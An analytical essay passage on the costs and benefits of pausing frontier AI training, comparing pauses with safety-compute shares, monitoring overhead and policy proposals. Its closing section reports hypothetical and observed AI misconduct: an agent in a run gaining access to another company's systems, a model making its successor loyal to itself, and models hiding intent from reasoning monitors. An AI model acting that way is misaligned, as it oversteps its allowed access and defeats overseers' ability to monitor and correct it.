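Gan doesn't calculate the effect of a two-week pause, but by his formula, one at the start of the period would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points, while one after about month 13 would raise it. Two unproductive weeks just before the end would raise it from 75% to about 81%, because the model is very dangerous by then and almost no later development remains to speed up.

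The saving also depends on the laboratory using its extra compute to catch up. If it resumes at its old pace to give safety researchers more time, it takes on the added exposure without the saving, and the researchers' work has to offset that exposure.

### What a productive pause is worth

With productive safety research, the effect of a pause is much larger. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at its usual 5% share of compute removes 8.3% of all later risk. Ignoring any growth in compute, the value of a short pause is then

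*value per month = share of later risk removed × risk still ahead − state risk while waiting*

A two-week pause at the start of the period lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1.5 percentage points if safety research continues at its usual level, and by about 3.2 points if the laboratory also moves the compute from its paused research to safety. The value of a pause shrinks toward the end of the period because less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. It turns negative at month 15.9 with the usual safety research and at month 16.7 with the extra compute.

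These falls are far above the break-even point, but they start from a 75% chance of catastrophe. Two weeks of ordinary safety research remove about 4% of the total risk, which is a more useful figure because it applies to any starting risk. At that rate, a $570 million pause is worth its cost to a $1.5 trillion company if the total risk is about 1% or more, and a $5.7 billion pause is worth its cost if the risk is roughly 10% or more.

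The 8.3% figure is the weak point, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan chose the figure so that a one-year pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which is the AI Futures Project's guess about what strict risk limits could achieve. If a month of research removes a tenth as much danger as Gan assumes, the company would have to face a total risk of around 10% to justify even the cheaper pause.

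Gan's paper is mainly about whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline that limits delay. The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of about 1% per company per month, which it admits is enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Gan uses a similar ceiling to the Project's and a deadline under which no capability arrives more than 12 months late.

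Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so research would have to halve it almost six times. Even if the laboratory used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The laboratory has 30 months before the deadline, but it also needs compute to develop the model. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

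He shows that one policy works if the figure is at least 69%. Under this policy, the laboratory spends a year entirely on safety, then follows its original development path using its larger stock of compute. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, and an 8% risk of catastrophe remains. Putting all compute into safety for two weeks would lower later risk by only about 11%, so a short pause can fix a particular fault but does little to meet a target like this.

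The best time to pause also depends on whether knowledge gained now will still apply to later models. If it does, a long safety pause in Gan's scenario should begin at the start. If half of that knowledge is obsolete by the end and safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best start moves to month 9. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have the final system to study, which is another reason to save some of the available delay for later.

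### The compute overhang

A compute overhang is compute that builds up unused during a pause and allows faster progress afterward. Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms may keep improving while training is stopped, and that AI could then advance explosively when training resumes, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. People would also have had less time to adapt to weaker systems.

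The same catching up lowers risk in Gan's model, and the disagreement is about step risk. Gan assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed, and he acknowledges that his result for early pauses depends on this assumption. If faster gains are more dangerous, for example because engineers have less time to test each model, catching up could add more risk than it removes.

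The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. A laboratory can't store the chip-hours it doesn't use, so only newly delivered chips add to its capacity. On Gan's research clock, a laboratory that resumes after a year can do research twice as fast as when it stopped. After two weeks the gain is about 3%, which is too little for an explosive advance. The laboratory can avoid even that gain by choosing not to catch up.

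Preparation during the pause could add somewhat to the overhang. The AI Futures Project notes that companies might generate training data in advance, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A company that spent two weeks on this would resume with a larger advantage than its chips alone would give it.

The objection is much stronger against a pause of several years. The AI Futures Project calls the unused compute under an international agreement "dry tinder", because a very fast takeoff could follow if the agreement collapsed. To deter this, it has proposed that the parties be able to destroy one another's compute. It considers this less important for limits within the United States, which it expects to provide a year or so of extra time at most. Supporters of a long pause reply that a good agreement would limit chips and algorithms as well as training.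 That would shrink the overhang, but it requires far more control than one company has over its own training runs.

### How much Jones would spend on AI risk

Jones asks how much of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone, though he doesn't study pauses. He starts from the same $10 million per life, which implies that a person would pay $100,000, more than a year of American GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

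His baseline case has these assumptions:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, once, at the end of ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- A full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The lives of future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. In his January 2025 draft, halving either the risk, to 0.5%, or the value of a life lowers the figure to 8.3%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, the best amount averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations because the risk was negligible or spending did too little to reduce it. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. For the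 United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, over 500 times as much as the $570 million pause.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, but Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60%. The model appears to compare a decade of spending with a single year's consumption. If it counted all ten years of cost, the baseline would justify no spending, since spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about 30% of a year's GDP. At a 5% risk of extinction, the lower of the two medians Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the first dollars spent would again be worth about twice their cost.

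His broader argument still holds after this correction if the risk is high enough or the spending works well enough. It doesn't require concern for people not yet born, and Shulman and Thornley make the same point about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. But neither argument shows that a pause is an effective way to spend the money.

### The human cost of waiting

Delay could also cost lives, if it postpones an AI that would save them. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing, and argues that a superintelligent AI could prevent many of these deaths. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without such an AI. With it, their yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they can expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if

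*(1 − probability that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any probability below 97%. Jones reached a related conclusion in earlier work, where fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered mortality.

About 2.4 million people die in two weeks. If a pause delayed the end of ageing by that long, these deaths would matter far more than the cost of idle chips. The pause would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of AI killing all eight billion people by more than 2.4 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.03 percentage points. This is close to the company's break-even point, although it is calculated from deaths rather than idle chips.

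For a pause at one laboratory, 0.03 points is probably too high. The pause would delay life-saving AI by the full two weeks only if that laboratory would otherwise have developed it first and never made up the lost time. A five-day delay would lower the threshold to 0.01 points. Medicine can also improve without the most advanced AI. In an extension of the model from Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, economic growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks from AI.

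Bostrom's calculation deliberately includes only people alive today, and his preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that choosing the best timeline would require considering other important factors too. Future generations would lose everything to extinction but almost nothing to a two-week delay, so including them would lower the threshold further.

Even when Bostrom counts only living people, his models sometimes favor a pause. When the risk is low, the best choice is usually to launch at once. At higher risks, it is often to pause for a few months to a few years after developers have built the system and before they release it widely. He expects the first weeks or months of such a pause to be the most productive, because researchers can then study the system itself. He also warns that pausing too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when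 it would help more.

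## Slowing research instead of stopping it

A pause reduces risk mostly through the safety work that staff do during it, and they can do much of that work while training continues. A laboratory can keep its runs going and pay for extra monitoring, or move part of its compute to safety research for months. Both options keep the chips in use, but their costs continue for as long as the policy does and can exceed the cost of a two-week pause fairly quickly.

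### When a 20% overhead costs as much as a stop

OpenAI estimates that its expanded safety monitoring needs about 20 extra chip-hours for every 100 chip-hours of inference it covers. The monitoring covers RL training and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

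Suppose that a workload consists entirely of monitored inference, and that its chips would sit idle during a pause. A two-week stop wastes two weeks of the workload's compute. The overhead uses a fifth of a week's compute every week, so it costs as much as the stop after ten weeks. More generally,

*weeks until the costs are equal = weeks stopped × share of compute wasted ÷ (overhead × share of the workload that is inference)*

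| Assumptions | Weeks until the overhead costs as much as a two-week stop |
|---|---|
| All inference, all chips idle during the stop | 10 |
| Inference is 80% of the workload | 12.5 |
| Other work recovers half the value of the stopped chips | 5 |
| Both of these changes | 6.25 |
| Overhead of 10% instead of 20% | 20 |
| Overhead of 30% instead of 20% | 6.7 |

The last two rows matter because OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. For 100,000 B200 chips at the August market rate, the stop would waste $185 million, and monitoring would cost about $18.5 million a week.

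The table's figures are for a laboratory that can get extra chips for monitoring. If it has to use the workload's own chips instead, the work slows to 83% of its normal speed and is two weeks behind after 12 weeks.

Over a year, the overhead uses 10.4 weeks of the workload's compute, about as much as five two-week pauses would leave idle. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 lasted about 25 days in total. If both had idled the same monitored workload, 18 weeks of overhead would have used as much compute as the pauses left idle. A permanent overhead is therefore a poor choice if it only replaces an occasional pause. But it also protects the training between pauses, and it doesn't delay a launch if the company has enough chips.

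OpenAI used its summer pause to expand the monitoring, so it took on the overhead in addition to stopping, not as a substitute. It hasn't disclosed how much of its compute the monitoring covers, so the total cost is unknown. If the monitored inference made up a tenth of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute in 2026, a full year of monitoring would cost $1 billion.

### Spreading a cut over more weeks

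A laboratory can also reduce its capability research without stopping it. Giving up half of its research compute for four weeks frees as many chip-hours as a two-week stop, but should delay progress less. On Gan's research clock, research with half the compute still runs at 71% of full speed, so four weeks at that speed lose about 1.2 weeks of progress, compared with two weeks for the stop. Cutting a tenth of the compute for 20 weeks frees the same number of chip-hours and loses just over one week.

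Cutting research compute slows progress less than proportionally if labs drop the least useful experiments first. This doesn't apply to a single large training run, which would take about twice as long on half the chips. A gradual cut also frees compute for safety work slowly, so it helps little when engineers need to repair something before the next experiment.

### Gan's two sources of safety compute

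Gan examines a lasting shift towards safety in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. At full speed, a laboratory uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two uses, and Gan asks which choice reduces risk more for each unit of service that customers lose.

Taking the compute from customers reduces their service immediately but keeps every new capability on schedule. If it comes from capability research instead, customers keep their compute but wait longer for better models. Each percentage point of compute taken from research delays the end of the 18-month period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Customers also wait longer for the compute that research will free up when the period ends.

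Slowing research also gives researchers more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but it leaves the laboratory exposed to its existing models for longer. In Gan's baseline, the extra time to learn reduces risk by more than the longer exposure adds, so a unit of safety compute taken from research removes 25% more risk than one taken from customers. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes.

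Whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers could use after the period ends. If they could use more than 63.5% of the total, which Gan calls the funding threshold, they should give up some compute now because finishing on time is valuable to them. If they could use less, the laboratory should take the compute from capability research.

If customers can immediately use all the compute freed from research, their share rises to 95%, and taking compute from them removes about 35% more risk per unit of lost service than taking it from research. If their share can never exceed 45%, taking compute from research removes about 32% more risk per unit of lost service than taking it from customers.

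### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends mainly on how much a research cut delays progress, how much researchers learn from extra safety compute, and how quickly additional service loses value for customers. It also depends on the total service customers give up, which in the baseline is 11.5% over the period, or about 2.1 months' worth.

| Change to the baseline | Funding threshold | Who should give up compute |
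|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on how much customers can use |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research |
| Research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half | 116% | Research |
| Extra service loses value faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 239.9% | Research |
| Extra service loses value more slowly (power of ¾) | 42.9% | Customers |
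| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Customers give up three times as much service | 106.5% | Research |

A threshold above 100% means that research should give up the compute no matter how much of it customers could use. The threshold stays between 60% and 64% whether the period lasts 9, 18 or 36 months. The probability of catastrophe at full speed doesn't affect it.

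### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

Gan finds that, with the other inputs unchanged, extra safety compute should always come from research once research uses more than 64% of the total. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went elsewhere. On those figures, the extra safety compute should come from capability research.

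The margin is smaller than it looks because the 73% includes free access to Claude. Without it, the figure is 66%. If about 6% of that was safety research, capability research and internal use together took at least 62%, just below Gan's 64% cutoff. These are minimum figures, so the true share could still be above the cutoff, but some of the internal use may not be capability research.

Evidence on prices supports the same conclusion more strongly. A price elasticity just above one implies that extra service quickly loses value to customers. Using that elasticity in Gan's model raises the threshold far above 100%, but it is a short-run estimate.

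The answer may differ at other laboratories. Gan cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about half its compute on research in 2025, well below his cutoff. At that share, customers should give up the compute if they could use most of the compute that research later frees.

### From 75% to 51%, on assumed inputs

In the baseline, customers give up 11.5% of their service, and the freed compute goes to safety research. If the split stays constant, safety's share of compute rises from 5% to 14.8% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Tripling safety compute speeds up safety learning by only about 36%, because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

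Giving safety research more compute at the beginning works better. The best schedule he found gives it more than a third of all compute at first and returns its share to 5% by about month 15. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger at full speed is smaller. Early safety knowledge helps protect against nearly all the risks that follow, and customers lose less when compute is still scarce and models are weaker.

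At this budget, the choice of source has little effect on the risk. Letting the laboratory cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. If customers give up three times as much, also cutting capability research lowers the risk by 2 to 8 points.

Gan assumed the 50, 5 and 45% shares, the value customers place on service, and the returns to safety research. The risk figures are the AI Futures Project's guesses, including the 40% that he assumes would remain after a one-year pause at the start. If 50% remained, his best customer-funded schedule would end at 58% instead of 51%. If only 30% remained, it would end at 43%.

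The baseline assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, for example because very capable AI that is still under control helps make its successors safe. If the final model stayed as dangerous after that, except for any reduction in danger from safety research, the probability of catastrophe would be above 99% even with a constant larger safety share.

The direction of the main result is therefore more reliable than the 51%. More safety compute lowers the risk in all 13 versions of the technology that Gan tried, but the size of the reduction depends on numbers that nobody has measured. His model also covers many months of rapid progress at one regulated laboratory, so it can't show whether a two-week change in shares would match a two-week pause.

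### The AI Futures Project's proposal

The AI Futures Project published its own proposals for the United States in August 2026 and called them tentative. It suggests starting with the simplest measure and moving to better but more difficult ones:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for customers;
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish;
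- as an alternative to minimum shares, a rule that only models trained at least nine months earlier can help with AI research;
- a ceiling on each company's risk, which outside assessors would estimate.

The minimum shares would be a much larger change than anything in the baseline of Gan's model. In the first half of 2026, at most 34% of Anthropic's compute spending went to outside users, including free ones, and the company would have had to double that share. If safety's share of research compute was about 6% throughout the half-year, Anthropic's safety compute would have had to rise about sixfold, to $2.2 billion.

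Only 5% would remain for capability research. The Project assumes that published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research. By Gan's square-root rule, a laboratory that had been spending 62% on capability research would then progress at about 40% of its former speed. A full stop would instead bring its speed close to zero.

A laboratory could try to evade the limits by having an outside company rent its model, generate training data and sell the data back. The Project would forbid laboratories from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, and auditors with extensive access would check that laboratories were serving customers as they claimed. A laboratory would also need enough customers to use 70% of its chips, and it is far from certain to find them.

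The nine-month rule resembles Anthropic's 14-day rule but lasts nearly 20 times as long. It leaves all the chips available and slows research most when models are improving fastest. The Project prefers this timing because a fixed limit on compute adds most of the extra time early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research.

In Gan's model, the best schedules that cut capability research do so mainly at the start, because an early delay gives researchers more time before every later capability. Much of the disagreement is about whether safety research becomes much more productive as models improve. In Gan's baseline, that productivity would have to more than triple over the period before it could make sense to raise safety's compute relative to customers' later on.

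The Project is confident that aggressive limits should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to begin sooner, but all favour a moderate trial immediately, such as a safety minimum of 5 to 20%. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes a policy that would encourage companies to move compute and staff towards customer service, new applications or safety research, but only if automated AI research became dangerous enough.

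### Compute promised and compute spent

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Because that amount was fixed, it would be less than 7% of the company's compute if the total tripled.

OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this work in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. A pledge of a fixed percentage means little if nobody outside the company can check it.

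In a 2024 *Science* article cited by Gan, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Current spending appears to be much lower. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic's safety share was about 6% in a sample week in July 2026, and 12% for research that AI itself carried out. The company called these figures conservative because it classed work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally.

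In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes the same 6 to 12% as "safety monitoring". That wording could mislead, because monitoring is part of running a model, while safety research is meant to make later models safer too. A laboratory that counted both towards a 20% promise could meet much of it without doing any new research.

Published research is a poor guide to these shares. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a LessWrong post that compares three companies' output, finds a declining safety share at Anthropic but notes that it gives a major paper and a short blog post the same weight. A commenter on the post raises the more serious objection that laboratories publish little of the work that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't work out the total amount of research.

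Anthropic has proposed that companies regularly report how much compute they devote to AI research and development, as Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains. Such reports would help outsiders judge the pace of development, but outsiders would still need a way to separate safety research from the rest.

### Telling safety research from capability research

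The same work often makes AI systems both safer and more useful. After its summer pause, OpenAI set out to improve the models that score its AI systems during training, so that these models would detect unsafe behaviour more reliably. Better scoring models could also catch careless work, which might make the resulting systems more useful to customers.

The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and it expects companies to know far more about their own work than a regulator does. It would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used safety compute to improve its models would then be using its own compute but sharing the benefit with its rivals. If the rules required too much openness, however, companies might protect their best methods by keeping them out of the experiments, which would make the findings less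 relevant to real models. The Project would therefore allow some exceptions and start with a safety compute minimum of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies used it all for capabilities.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of why classification matters. In one case, each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Safety spending then delays progress less, so a regulator who knew about this overlap could require more of it. Not knowing about it can leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary at the baseline budget, when customers can use all the freed compute. In the tests without this overlap, not knowing how productive safety research is makes almost no difference.

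The choice between slowing and stopping capability research also depends on how much safety research relies on it. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, another LessWrong post, compares opposing views on this. A full stop does little harm to safety if researchers can learn most of what they need from theory and older models. If they need the newest models, a long stop would eventually leave them without the systems they most need to study. Two weeks is probably too short for this to matter, as long as researchers can keep running their existing models.

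### When the running job is the danger

If a training run is itself causing harm, neither monitoring nor a larger research budget can substitute for stopping it. If an agent in the run has gained access to another company's systems, for example, moving a tenth of the laboratory's compute to safety research would not end that access.

Running the training job more slowly would not help much, because it leaves step risk (the danger in each step of development) unchanged and adds state risk (the danger that builds up the longer the current situation lasts). A slowdown reduces the overall danger only if people use the extra time to make the remaining steps safer, and they may not have that time.

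When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company gives staff 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The AI Futures Project describes a model that tries to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to people. Slowing down would probably help, but the Project would rather withdraw the model and wait until good safeguards are ready.

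A stop is also necessary when the laboratory can no longer trust its monitoring. OpenAI's research found that checking a model's written reasoning can lead the model to hide its intent, according to The Next Web. If engineers suspect this has happened, they can't find out by paying 20% more for the same checks.

The risk can also come from a model that hasn't been trained yet. Anthropic delayed its next base model partly because someone might steal the weights. Training the model at half speed would have postponed that risk, but the company would still have had to secure its systems before the weights were worth stealing.

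A stop can be limited to individual actions. Anthropic screens every action that agents take on its main internal platform, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to Soni. That is over 21,000 blocks in a month, while the rest of the work continued.

Stopping a whole cluster over a false alarm is affordable too. Leaving 100,000 B200 chips idle for a day wastes about $13 million of computing at the August rate. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a reasonable price if stopping removes even a one-in-110,000 chance of an accident that would destroy the company.
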